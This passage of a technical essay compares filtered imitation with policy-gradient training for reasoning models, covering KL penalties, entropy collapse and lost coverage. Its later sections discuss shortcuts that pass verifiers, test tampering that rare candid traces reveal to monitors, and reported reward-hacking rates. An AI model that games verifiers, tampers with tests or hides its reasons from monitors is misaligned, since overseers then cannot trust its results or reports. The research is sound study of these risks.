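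Filtering the filtered target again with the same exact verifier removes nothing, because the target's success rate is already 1 and −log 1 = 0. If fine-tuning reproduced the target perfectly, a hundred rounds would change the traces no more than one round does.

### Why further rounds still add pressure

A model fine-tuned on thousands of correct solutions may still make arithmetic mistakes. The next round of filtering then removes those failures and again favours whichever kind of trace fails less often.

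Suppose a model writes its traces in two styles, each half the time. One style leads to a right answer 90% of the time and the other 30% of the time. Suppose also that fine-tuning changes how often the model uses each style but not how often each style leads to a right answer. Of every 100 attempts in the first round, the filter keeps 45 in the better style and 15 in the worse one, so the better style's share rises to 45/60, or 75%. Each further round triples the odds of the better style over the worse one.

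| Rounds completed | Share of the better style | Overall success rate | Divergence of the style choice from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 0 bits |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 2 | 90% | 84% | 0.53 bits |
| 3 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 0.78 bits |

The exact filtered target for this model lies 0.74 bits from the original model. Changing the choice of style accounts for only 0.19 of those bits, and making the answers reliable accounts for the other 0.55. A model that cannot make its answers more reliable can improve only by changing its traces, and after three rounds its choice of style alone has moved more than 0.74 bits from the original. Restarting each fine-tuning from the original model, as ReST-EM does, would not undo this, because the training samples still come from the latest model.

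Policy gradient produces the same shift. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with PPO on arithmetic puzzles and harder mathematics, and sorted the traces into patterns, such as checking each step or checking only at the end. They measured a pattern's success rate by giving a model the beginning of a trace that followed the pattern and letting the model finish it. After training, the models used the more successful patterns much more often, while the success rate within a pattern sometimes hardly changed. Chen and colleagues also prove that training can converge on the single most successful pattern in a simplified model that picks a pattern and then an answer.

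When the filter uses graded scores, repeated rounds also add pressure because there is nearly always a better sample to find. If fine-tuning reproduced the selected distribution perfectly, three rounds of RAFT that each keep the best of four responses would have the same effect as one round that keeps the best of 64. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeated retraining on samples selected by preference raises the average reward and shrinks its variance to zero.

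*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) ran such loops for 25 rounds on an image generator. Selecting by a single reward damaged quality and diversity, and a mixture of three rewards did best. In 30 rounds on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a balanced mixture of helpfulness and safety rewards also preserved the variety of the model's wording.

### Styles that make no difference to success

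A style can take over by chance even if it does not improve the success rate. Suppose a round keeps 20 correct traces, and two equally successful styles are equally common. About one time in four, one of them will supply at least 13 of the 20. The fine-tuned model then uses that style about 65% of the time, and the next round samples from the new proportions, with nothing to pull them back to 50%. If a style's share falls to 5%, the chance that it is missing from the next 20 kept traces is more than one in three.

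*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) isolated this effect for GRPO in a toy model that chose among 300 possible responses. The 40 correct responses formed two groups of 20, which started with equal probability and together held about 96% of the total. With 8, 16 or 32 samples per update, the groups' probabilities drifted apart, generally faster with fewer samples. With unlimited samples, they would have stayed equal.

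In a larger set of 900 runs, some with groups of unequal size, one correct group fell below an average of one sample per batch within 1,000 updates in 92.4% of runs. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates. The 92.4% figure partly reflects the set-up, since the smaller group in the most lopsided runs started at only about 1.5 expected samples per batch. The low recovery rate is stronger evidence that lost styles rarely return. The runs included a small KL penalty, which did not prevent these declines.

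Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* that STaR and GRPO lose diversity in different ways. In their equations, STaR boosts each correct trace in proportion to its share of the total probability of correct traces, so any early lead grows until one trace displaces the rest. GRPO boosts all correct traces equally, and only sampling noise narrows the set.

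That contrast depends on how the equations represent an update. Suppose a model stores a separate score for every trace and has two correct traces, with probabilities of 30% and 10%. On average, a plain gradient step on fresh samples raises the first trace's score three times as much as the second's, so the ratio between their probabilities widens. This happens under REINFORCE, GRPO and filtered imitation, because their average updates for a single prompt point in the same direction. If filtered imitation keeps training on the same samples until it fits them, the ratio returns to three to one, as in the data. Policy gradient draws new samples first, so its next step starts from the wider ratio. In this model, the more common trace gains more from frequent resampling than from discarding failures. Language models share parameters between traces, which makes the effect harder to predict.

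### What a KL penalty aims at

Policy gradient with a KL penalty maximises

average R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R is the reward, 1 or 0, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model could represent any distribution, the best one would be

π_β(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(R/β)

The softened target multiplies the probability of each correct text, relative to each failed one, by the same factor, e^(1/β). The ratios between correct texts therefore stay the same, as in the filtered target, but failures keep some probability. Raising a success rate from 25% to 90% multiplies the odds by 27, which takes a β of about 0.30. At a β of 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and a model that starts at 25% has a softened target that is correct more than 99.9% of the time. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.1 as a strong penalty, so in practice the softened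 target is often almost the same as the filtered one.

The same β can imply very different targets for different models. Dymetman calculates that a target success rate of 90% requires a β of about 0.23 if the model starts at 10%, and about 0.45 if it starts at 50%. He suggests choosing the desired success rate and working out β from it.

In the two-style example, where the answer step cannot improve, the success rates differ by 0.6, so the best trade-off multiplies the odds of the better style by e^(0.6/β). With a β of 0.3, the better style stops at 88%, slightly short of what two rounds of filtering would produce. With a β of 0.1, it reaches 99.8%, which would take between five and six rounds of filtering. If training finds the optimum, the penalty therefore sets a limit that more updates do not change, while each extra round of filtering multiplies the odds again.

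The penalty also has to be implemented correctly. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) examines several implementations whose average gradient differs from the one the designers wanted.

### Forward and reverse KL

Kruszewski and colleagues show that fine-tuning on filtered samples from the original model minimises the forward KL divergence between target and model, KL(π* ‖ π), while policy gradient with a penalty minimises the reverse, KL(π ‖ π_β). The forward divergence averages over what the target would write, so it becomes large if the model almost never writes some of it. The reverse divergence becomes large if the model often writes something the target almost never would, because it averages over the model's own writing.

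Suppose the target uses two correct styles equally, but the model uses one of them only once in 10,000 attempts. The forward divergence is 5.6 bits and would grow without limit if the model dropped that style altogether, whereas the reverse divergence is close to its maximum of 1 bit. If the model instead uses both styles equally but fails 10% of the time, the forward divergence is 0.15 bits, and the reverse divergence is about 0.8 bits with a β of 0.1 and an original success rate of 25%. Imitation of filtered samples therefore tends to cover every correct style, even if it also produces some failures. Penalised policy gradient tends to avoid failures, which can mean concentrating on a few styles.

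If a model could represent its target exactly, the choice of divergence would not affect the final optimum. Dymetman uses a tiny model that cannot do this. It generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the original model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The model in training conditions only on the previous token, so it chooses the last token without access to the first.

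| Training objective | Result in Dymetman's toy model |
|---|---|
| Penalised reward, β = 0.2 | 97% of outputs are 000, 111 or 222 |
| Penalised reward, β = 0.1 | 97% of outputs are 000 |
| Forward KL to the filtered target | outputs stay varied, but only about 39% are correct |

Dymetman stresses the lost diversity, but the forward divergence also has a serious drawback here, since it barely improves the success rate. Some narrowing is unavoidable, because a model with this limitation can be correct every time only if each middle token always has the same neighbours, so it can use at most three of the nine correct sequences.

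The last stage of the collapse, from three sequences to one, has a different cause. A model that spread its outputs over 000, 111 and 222 would also always be correct and would be closer to the original, so it would score higher on the penalised objective. Gradient ascent evidently failed to reach that solution. Dymetman similarly found that a model able to represent the filtered target exactly still collapsed when the penalty was weak. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse.

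Kruszewski and colleagues built a family of objectives between the two divergences and found the expected trade-off between accuracy and coverage in a theorem-proving experiment. But the forward divergence protects coverage of the original model's correct texts only in the first round. In later rounds the samples come from the latest model, so the target no longer includes styles that have disappeared.

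Training a model to cover a target distribution can also weaken its other abilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that one might expect ordinary fine-tuning to cause less forgetting than policy gradient, because the forward divergence covers every mode. But if the training text comes from elsewhere, fitting it can pull probability away from what the model had already learned, while the reverse divergence can shift one mode and leave the rest alone. Filtered imitation should be less exposed to this problem, since its training text comes from the model itself.

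### Policy gradient with no penalty

Without a penalty, the objective is the success rate alone. A model gets the maximum score of 1 whether it always writes the same correct solution or spreads its attempts over a thousand correct solutions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that every distribution containing only correct texts is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Where training stops therefore depends on factors such as the starting model, the step size and the random samples drawn along the way.

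*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) considers rewards with a single best output. Maximising such a reward without a KL penalty puts all the probability on that output, even if many others are nearly as good. A right-or-wrong verifier rewards all correct outputs equally, so the model can maximise reward without favouring one over another, but it can also do so while producing only one of them.

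In the two-style example, the better style always succeeds more often, so policy gradient keeps pushing its share toward 100%, as endless rounds of filtering would. The two methods differ here in speed, which depends on the step size and on how many times each resamples.

### Does selection preserve correlations that training destroys?

Even if both methods reach the same success rate, they might differ in what else they change. A commenter named davidad made this argument under *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (Buck, 2022), a post about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings. Raters judge by imperfect signs, such as whether an answer looks well reasoned. In ordinary text, those signs tend to accompany real qualities such as consistency. He argued that filtering a model's outputs keeps this correlation,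 while reinforcement learning breaks it by optimising the signs directly.

Erik Jenner illustrated the idea with two correlated Gaussian (bell-curve) variables. Let X be the score a trainer can measure and Y the quality the trainer wants, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be 0.5. If the trainer draws 1,000 pairs and picks the one with the highest X, its X will be about 3.2 on average and its Y about 1.6. The trainer could instead change the distribution's parameters so that the average X is 3.2. If that change moves only X, the average Y stays at 0.

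Buck replied that a KL penalty changes this conclusion, because the ideal result of penalised training is the original distribution reweighted by the score. In Jenner's example, moving the average of X to 3.2 and leaving Y alone puts the new distribution about 10.1 bits from the old one. Moving the average of Y up to 1.6 as well reduces that distance to 7.6 bits, because high values of both already tended to occur together. The penalty therefore favours the change that preserves the correlation, if the model can make it.

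Sam Marks gave an example of a model that cannot represent the filtered distribution. The model divides a fixed amount of influence among three components: one makes outputs true and persuasive, one only true, and one only persuasive. If a trainer rewards persuasiveness and the third component is the most persuasive, reinforcement learning gives it all the influence, and average truthfulness falls to zero. By contrast, filtering the original mixture's outputs for persuasiveness also raises truthfulness. Paul Christiano answered that the result depends on the model's inability to represent the filtered distribution. Marks doubted that the example explained much of the failure seen in practice, partly because picking the best of many samples also goes wrong when the selection is strong.

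Another commenter, LawrenceC, described a case in which graded rewards cause the trouble. Suppose a million ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one nonsense sentence scores 100,000. Keeping everything above 99 gives the nonsense a 1-in-10,000 chance of selection, but maximising the average score makes a model repeat it endlessly. Rewarding every sentence above 99 equally would protect policy gradient too, since the nonsense would earn no more than any other passing sentence. LawrenceC also pointed out that reinforcement learning often finds texts so unlikely under the original model that selection would need about 10 trillion samples to reach them. Filtering may seem safer partly because filtering that hard is impractical. In the experiment that Buck cited, the two methods produced outputs of similar true quality when their measured scores were equal.

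These arguments mostly concern selecting outputs from a fixed model. Filtered imitation also trains on the selected outputs, which changes the model's parameters. In the Gaussian example, X and Y stay linked after this training. If each round keeps the half of the samples with the higher X and fits a new pair of Gaussians to them, the average X rises to 0.80 and then to 1.28, and the average Y rises to 0.40 and then to 0.64. Y keeps gaining half as much as X because the kept samples include their Y values, and fine-tuning reproduces both.

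The link between passing the filter and sound reasoning can fail when a model has more than one way to pass. Suppose a model reasons honestly in 99% of attempts and passes half of those, while in the other 1% it uses a shortcut that always passes. At first, 98% of passing traces are honest, so passing is good evidence of sound reasoning. But if the honest attempts do not become more reliable, each round of filtering doubles the odds of the shortcut. The model uses it in 2% of attempts after one round and 56% after seven, when only 28% of passing traces are honest. Policy gradient with a penalty coefficient β of 0.1 would end with the shortcut in 60% of attempts, and with no penalty the share would approach 100%.

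## What does each method gain in accuracy and lose in diversity?

Policy gradient tends to gain more accuracy than a single round of filtered imitation. The gap almost closes when filtered imitation draws new attempts as often as policy gradient does, but training repeatedly on fresh successes alone makes a model's attempts become similar sooner. Researchers track this loss of diversity through entropy and coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts (pass@k for a large k).

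Training can raise a model's accuracy while reducing its coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%, for an average accuracy of 15.5%. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and cuts it to zero on the second, accuracy nearly triples to 45%, but pass@256 drops to 50%.

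### How the debate began

In 2024, filtered imitation looked at least as good as policy gradient. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared expert iteration with PPO on GSM8K, using Llama-2 models first fine-tuned on human solutions. Each round of expert iteration drew 96 attempts per question, kept the distinct correct ones and trained on them starting from the pretrained model. PPO continued from the fine-tuned model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, greedy accuracy rose from 41% to 48% under expert iteration and to 44–46% under PPO with a reward only at the end. Pass@96 also rose, from 72% to 80% under expert iteration and to 77–79% under PPO.

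Expert iteration used about ten times as many attempts as PPO in this experiment, although both methods took about a day to train. When the researchers left out the human solutions, PPO scored 32% on GSM8K and expert iteration scored 31%, but on SVAMP, another set of word problems, expert iteration scored 58% and PPO 44%.

Imitating the human solutions caused the clearest loss of diversity in these experiments. Increasing the number of passes over them from two to four raised greedy accuracy from 36% to 41%, but lowered pass@96 from 76% to 72% and the average number of distinct correct solutions per training question from 3.7 to 2.9. Expert iteration and PPO avoided this loss by generating new training data, but their coverage was only slightly better than that of the lightly fine-tuned model. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that neither method explored far beyond solutions the model could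 already produce.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after policy-gradient training. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine points higher than the trained one at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the original model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

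To check whether lucky guesses explain the original models' success at large k, Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved (success rate below 5%). The original model had at least one valid trace for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are hard to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also tracked the loss of coverage during training on 2,000 competition problems. Accuracy on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results, but all six were forms of policy gradient, so the experiment could not show whether filtered imitation would have kept more coverage. The researchers also tested a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It beat its original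 at every k because R1's traces contained reasoning that the smaller model lacked. A model that imitates its own traces has no such outside source. The researchers left open whether much longer policy-gradient training would eventually overtake the original model.

### The same prompts and the same verifier

Chaudhry (2026) directly compared GRPO and RFT in *Is It RL or Data?*, using a synthetic task. The model had to take a range of integers, apply a series of filters and transformations, and report a result such as the count or the median. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same prompts and verifier.

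For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 attempts per prompt from the original model in a single round, then fine-tuned on the correct ones for several passes. GRPO made 300 updates, each using eight new attempts at each of eight prompts. Two of the prompt sets had 100 prompts each, one all easy and the other a mix of easy, medium and hard, so each method had 19,200 attempts per set. The third set kept only the 73 mixed prompts that the original model solved between one and seven times out of eight, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with identical results. On this set, RFT had 14,016 attempts and GRPO again had 19,200. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each version of RFT but only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain the result.

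After training on the curated prompts, GRPO reached 77.8% greedy accuracy on 300 test problems and RFT reached 66.9%. GRPO also led by 8.4 points after training on the easy prompts and by 9.2 points after training on the mixed ones. The table gives the range across the three prompt sets. Sampled accuracy is the average over eight attempts at a temperature of 1.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Greedy accuracy on hard problems | Sampled accuracy | Pass@64 |
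|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 29.0% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, one round | 65.9–69.6% | 23.3–29.7% | 51.2–54.4% | 94.0–96.3% |
| RFT, three rounds | 70.1% | not given | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 74.3–78.8% | 40.7–58.0% | 70.1–77.1% | 95.7–96.7% |
| GRPO, rewarded for format only | 63.7% | not given | 60.3% | 94.0% |

Hard problems accounted for 85% of GRPO's accuracy gain after training on mixed prompts and 76% after training on curated ones. RFT had few hard examples to learn from, because it pooled the kept traces from all prompts, and only 595 of the 7,961 traces in the mixed set came from hard prompts. Chaudhry suggests that capping the number of traces per prompt might narrow the gap with GRPO. But access to hard prompts cannot fully explain the gap, because GRPO raised accuracy on hard problems from 29.0% to 40.7% even when it trained only on easy ones.

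RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated prompts than on the mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted that curation would give it most of GRPO's advantage. That difference is about as large as the variation from running the same model on different machines. The number of updates doesn't explain GRPO's lead either, since GRPO made 300 and RFT made between 1,664 and 6,920.

Resampling explains part of the 10.9-point accuracy gap between RFT and GRPO. Chaudhry repeated RFT for three rounds on the curated prompts, sampling each new round from the latest model, and accuracy rose by 3.2 points, about 30% of the gap. However, the repeated version also trained on more samples and made more updates. The other 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of failed attempts, its 300 refreshes of the sampling model instead of three, its higher learning rate or its larger number of attempts, and the experiment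 does not separate these causes.

In the format-only run, GRPO rewarded any finished attempt that stated an explicit answer, right or wrong, and sampled accuracy still rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, a larger gain than RFT's. RFT's gain could therefore come entirely from learning to state an answer and stop. GRPO's gain in greedy accuracy needs another explanation, because the format-only reward lowered greedy accuracy.

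GRPO's traces were also longer. Chaudhry cut off every attempt at 4,352 tokens and marked unfinished answers wrong, which affected 3.0–8.7% of GRPO's test answers and 2.0–3.1% of RFT's. If every unfinished RFT answer had been right and every unfinished GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of longer problems, 26–48% of GRPO's answers reached the limit, too many to draw a firm conclusion. When Chaudhry doubled the limit for the models trained on curated prompts, GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points on the test problems and 11.5 on the longer ones.

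With 64 attempts per problem, the advantage disappeared. The original model solved 98.0% of the first 100 test problems, GRPO 95.7–96.7% and single-round RFT 94.0–96.3%. GRPO thus made the model much more reliable without enlarging the set of problems it could solve, and RFT kept no more coverage than GRPO. The trained models solved only about one to four fewer problems than the original, whose 98% score left little room to measure differences. The results also come from one synthetic task and one small model, so they cannot establish which method generally preserves more coverage.

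### Filtered imitation that resamples at every step

Chaudhry found a gap of about ten points, whereas Xiong and colleagues found a near tie on ordinary mathematics problems. In each iteration, their RAFT took 1,024 prompts from a pool of about 860,000 problems and sampled four attempts at each from the current model. A variant, RAFT++, also trained only on successes but added PPO's probability ratio and clipping to make several updates per batch safer.

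| Method | Failed attempts used? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

On the Qwen model, turning RAFT into RAFT++ by adding the ratio and clipping raised average accuracy across three mathematics tests by 3.8 points. Switching from RAFT++ to GRPO added only 0.2 points. Training on failed attempts did not guarantee higher accuracy, since plain REINFORCE used them and had lower average accuracy than RAFT++ on both models.

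RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed sharply at around iteration 100, and GRPO overtook it. Its entropy had fallen much faster than GRPO's on both models, and its KL divergence from the original model had grown faster. Xiong and colleagues infer that once the model trained with RAFT++ was writing nearly the same solutions each time, it had few new successes to learn from.

They tested this on the LLaMA model by widening the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, a change known as clip-higher. The limit mainly restrains rare tokens, because a token with a probability of 90% can rise to 100% without reaching even the old limit. If a token started at 1% and rose by the full amount allowed in ten successive batches, it would reach about 6% under the old limit and about 12% under the new one. With the wider limit, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved more in the later stages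 of training.

Xiong and colleagues measured entropy and average accuracy, not pass@k. Their experiment therefore shows that training only on successes makes the model's outputs less varied faster, but not how many problems the model can no longer solve.

### Why successes alone narrow a model faster

On fresh samples, discarding failures does not change the average direction of an update, so something else must cause the faster narrowing. One cause may be the updates on prompts that the model has already mastered. Suppose a model always solves a prompt and uses each of two equally good styles half the time. If it makes four attempts, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, so the balance of styles does not change. RAFT++ reinforces all four. Five times out of eight, the attempts do not split two and two, and the update favours the style that appeared more often. This lowers entropy because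 the styles were evenly balanced before the update.

Such prompts become more common as training succeeds. In Chaudhry's GRPO runs on mixed prompts, the share of groups with uniform results rose from 26–29% in the first 25 updates to 61–70% in the last 25. An experiment by Xiong and colleagues also fits this account. Entropy under REINFORCE was steadier after they removed prompts on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.

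Policy gradient also lowers entropy, for a reason that applies to both methods. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, use an approximate rule that Cui and colleagues derived in 2025. For a simple model that stores a separate score for each choice a, with probability pₐ and advantage Aₐ, one update changes the entropy H by about

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log pₐ, pₐ · Aₐ)

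where η is the step size and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy falls when the choices that are already likely also have positive advantages. Suppose a model starts a problem by adding 70% of the time and multiplying 30% of the time, and only multiplying works. As multiplying rises to 50%, entropy grows from 0.88 bits to 1 bit. As it rises further to 95%, entropy shrinks to 0.29 bits. A model that is right more often than not on most prompts spends most of its training in that second phase.

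Penalising failures can slow this, because lowering the probability of a common mistake spreads probability over the alternatives. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tests training on successes and on failures separately. Entropy fell quickly and responses became shorter with successes only, while entropy stayed higher and responses became longer with failures only. This may help explain why Chaudhry's GRPO models wrote more than the RFT ones. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended questions, where reward also improved faster with failures only.

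Neither penalising failures nor reinforcing successes is enough by itself. Xinyu Zhu and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Chaudhry, found that penalising failures alone often matched GRPO, while reinforcing successes alone raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at larger k. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* limits the first finding to certain models. On one Qwen mathematics model, training only on failures matched but did not beat the pass@32 of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In general, both one-sided methods damaged the model's reasoning as training went on.

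### Coverage of formal proofs

Filtered imitation can preserve diversity if its target stays tied to the original model. The best evidence comes from Kruszewski and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Because any proof that passes is valid, lucky answers cannot inflate pass@k. They used 10,000 solvable problems and held back 200 for testing.

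The methods' objectives ranged from the forward KL divergence, which penalises a model for dropping correct texts, to nearly the reverse KL divergence, which mainly penalises failures. The last column of the table shows how varied the model's tactics were. A tactic is a command that transforms the statement to be proved.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Entropy of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 |
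| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 |
| GRPO, penalty β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 2.13 |
| Forward KL | 61.8% | 88.0% | 2.64 |
| Intermediate divergence (α = 0.96) | 69.6% | 86.0% | 2.04 |
| Nearly reverse KL (α = 0.999) | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 |

The model trained with GRPO scored 14.7 points higher than the original model with one attempt per problem, but 5.5 points lower, or 11 fewer problems solved, with 256 attempts. The original model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. The model trained with forward KL gained only 6.5 points in accuracy, but it solved three more problems than the original model did with 256 attempts.

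Part of the forward method's advantage in coverage may therefore come from changing the model less. A fairer test compares methods with similar accuracy. GRPO and the intermediate divergence both had a pass@1 of about 70%, but pass@256 was 81.0% for GRPO and 86.0% for the intermediate divergence. The 86.0% may be partly luck, since a nearly identical setting (α = 0.97) had a pass@256 of only 81.5%.

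The forward KL method and RAFT++ both drew new attempts from the current model throughout training, but they weight correct proofs differently. Before subtracting a baseline, the forward KL method weights each correct proof by its probability in the filtered target divided by its probability under the current model. A correct proof gets a weight of 5 if the model writes it a fifth as often as it should, and 0.5 if the model writes it twice as often as it should. This pushes the model back towards the original proportions. RAFT++ instead counts every sampled success equally, apart from small adjustments within a batch, so a style that has become common supplies more of the next batch.

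Sampling once from the original model is another way to provide the correction, because the dataset fixes the proportions of correct traces before training starts. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on such a dataset follows the forward KL gradient, but they did not run RFT in their experiments. Chaudhry did, and RFT's coverage was no better than GRPO's. The test left little room for differences, but repeated passes over a finite dataset may also have limited RFT's coverage. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that RFT can overfit a fixed pool of samples, and Chaudhry's lowest RFT coverage, 94.0%, came from a model trained for eight passes over solutions to easy prompts.

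Repeated rounds need not destroy variety either. Pass@96 rose in the expert iteration experiments by Havrilla and colleagues. Each round added new solutions to those from earlier rounds and restarted training from the pretrained model. The old solutions kept successful styles in the training set even if the latest model had stopped using them. RAFT++ instead trained only on the latest model's successes and continued from that model's parameters.

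The results therefore conflict less than they appear to. Filtered imitation keeps variety when its data or its weights still reflect what the original model could do, and loses it quickly when it relies only on the current model's successes. The evidence for the first half of that claim comes from a proof, a related training method and older experiments with expert iteration. None of these studies compared the coverage of RFT, RAFT++ and GRPO at equal accuracy, which would be the most direct test.

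### When entropy collapses, and what helps

By 2026, researchers were calling the rapid loss of variety "entropy collapse", and much of the work on it concerned policy gradient. Stopping training sooner would prevent some of it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a standard set of mathematics problems. During the first five passes, accuracy improved on both the training problems and a separate test. After that, the model kept getting more reliable on the training problems, but test accuracy largely levelled off and the updates mostly narrowed the range of correct solutions.

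The amount of fine-tuning before GRPO also matters. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares models after 1 and 5.8 passes over their fine-tuning data. On the measure used, the lightly trained model had 4.3 times the entropy of the heavily trained one at step 10 of GRPO, and GRPO widened this to 12.3 times by step 400. The heavily trained model could still solve most of the same problems, but it wrote correct solutions to them less often.

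Continued narrowing may eventually reduce accuracy too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) groups a model's traces into strategies and proves, under its assumptions, that GRPO and two variants reduce the number of usable ones. A model needs some minimum number of strategies to solve a varied set of problems, so accuracy can hold up for a long time and then fall suddenly once too few remain. The paper proposes treating values more than three standard deviations from those seen in healthy training as a warning sign.

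The simplest remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward to encourage the model to vary its choices. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues against a uniform bonus because concentrating on a reliable solution does little harm on easy problems, but may remove the only approach that works on problems the model can barely solve. That argument favours limiting updates according to the problem. *PAEC* (2026) similarly objects that most remedies do not specify which tokens in a trace should vary. Other methods it surveys include clip-higher and weaker updates for the tokens that contribute most to the covariance in Cui and colleagues' rule.

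KL penalties preserve diversity only if they are strong enough. Yue and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.001 gave about the same accuracy as no penalty but much lower pass@128. The coefficient that preserved coverage on Lean proofs was 0.1, a hundred times larger, and it left accuracy more than nine points below that of unpenalised GRPO. Training directly for pass@k did even better on coverage, raising it to 87.5%, but barely improved accuracy, from 55.3% to 55.9%.

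Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which add random noise to a model's parameters, test the altered copies and move the parameters towards the copies that earned the most reward. With about the same amount of computation, GRPO produced larger average gains in pass@1, while evolution strategies produced higher pass@16 and pass@32. After training on GSM8K, GRPO fell below the original model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Both methods used reward from a verifier, so such a reward does not by itself make a model's outputs less diverse, and the way the method updates the model also matters.

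Entropy is nevertheless an imperfect indicator of coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the original model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original model's, because a higher temperature makes the trained model's choices more random but does not restore the solutions it had lost.

Rising entropy can also be a sign of training instability. In the unstable runs in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), entropy increased sharply as reward collapsed. The paper defines collapse as a fall in reward of more than half within 50 updates that lasts for at least ten updates. Suppressing token updates that would raise entropy made training more stable, while suppressing those that would lower it hastened the collapse. An entropy bonus could make such a run even less stable.

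### What less diversity means for traces

The Lean experiment shows most concretely how training can narrow written reasoning. Before GRPO, the model's choice of tactics was about as varied as an even choice among 17 options, and afterward it was about as varied as an even choice among five. For premises, the established results that a proof cites, the figure fell from about 63 to 13. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof word for word in all 16 attempts. Ordinary reasoning traces are less constrained than Lean code, but the same process can make their phrasing uniform, because a verifier that checks only the answer does not reward different ways of explaining it.

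Fixed phrasing can help or hinder monitoring. A model is easier to monitor if it always describes a given action in the same recognisable words. But if the usual wording hides the reason for an action, an investigator depends on the occasional trace where the reason is explicit. Suppose a model tampers with tests, and 1% of the traces where it does so contain an admission. Someone who reads 200 traces with tampering has an 87% chance of finding at least one admission. If training cuts the rate to 0.01%, the chance falls to 2%.

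None of these studies measured how often models write such candid traces, so the effect on them is inferred from the loss of other rare but successful traces. Outcome-only reward does not penalize candour itself. If candid and evasive traces succeed equally often, and each round of filtered imitation reproduces its kept samples exactly, a candid wording that starts with a 1% share has about a 1% chance of eventually replacing all the others, and otherwise it disappears. A higher temperature might bring back some of the lost traces, but an investigator who still has the original model could find more of them by sampling from that model.

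## Which method learns more reward hacking?

No published study appears to have trained the same model by both methods on the same exploitable task and compared hacking rates at equal accuracy. The highest rates come from policy gradient, which has taken models from almost no hacking to hacking in 79% or 96% of their attempts. But those runs sampled new attempts from the model at every step, while the filtered-imitation experiments resampled it between one and fifteen times. Both methods reinforce a hack that earns reward, and the final rate depends heavily on how soon the model first tries the hack and how much resampling follows.

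### Filters that accept hacks

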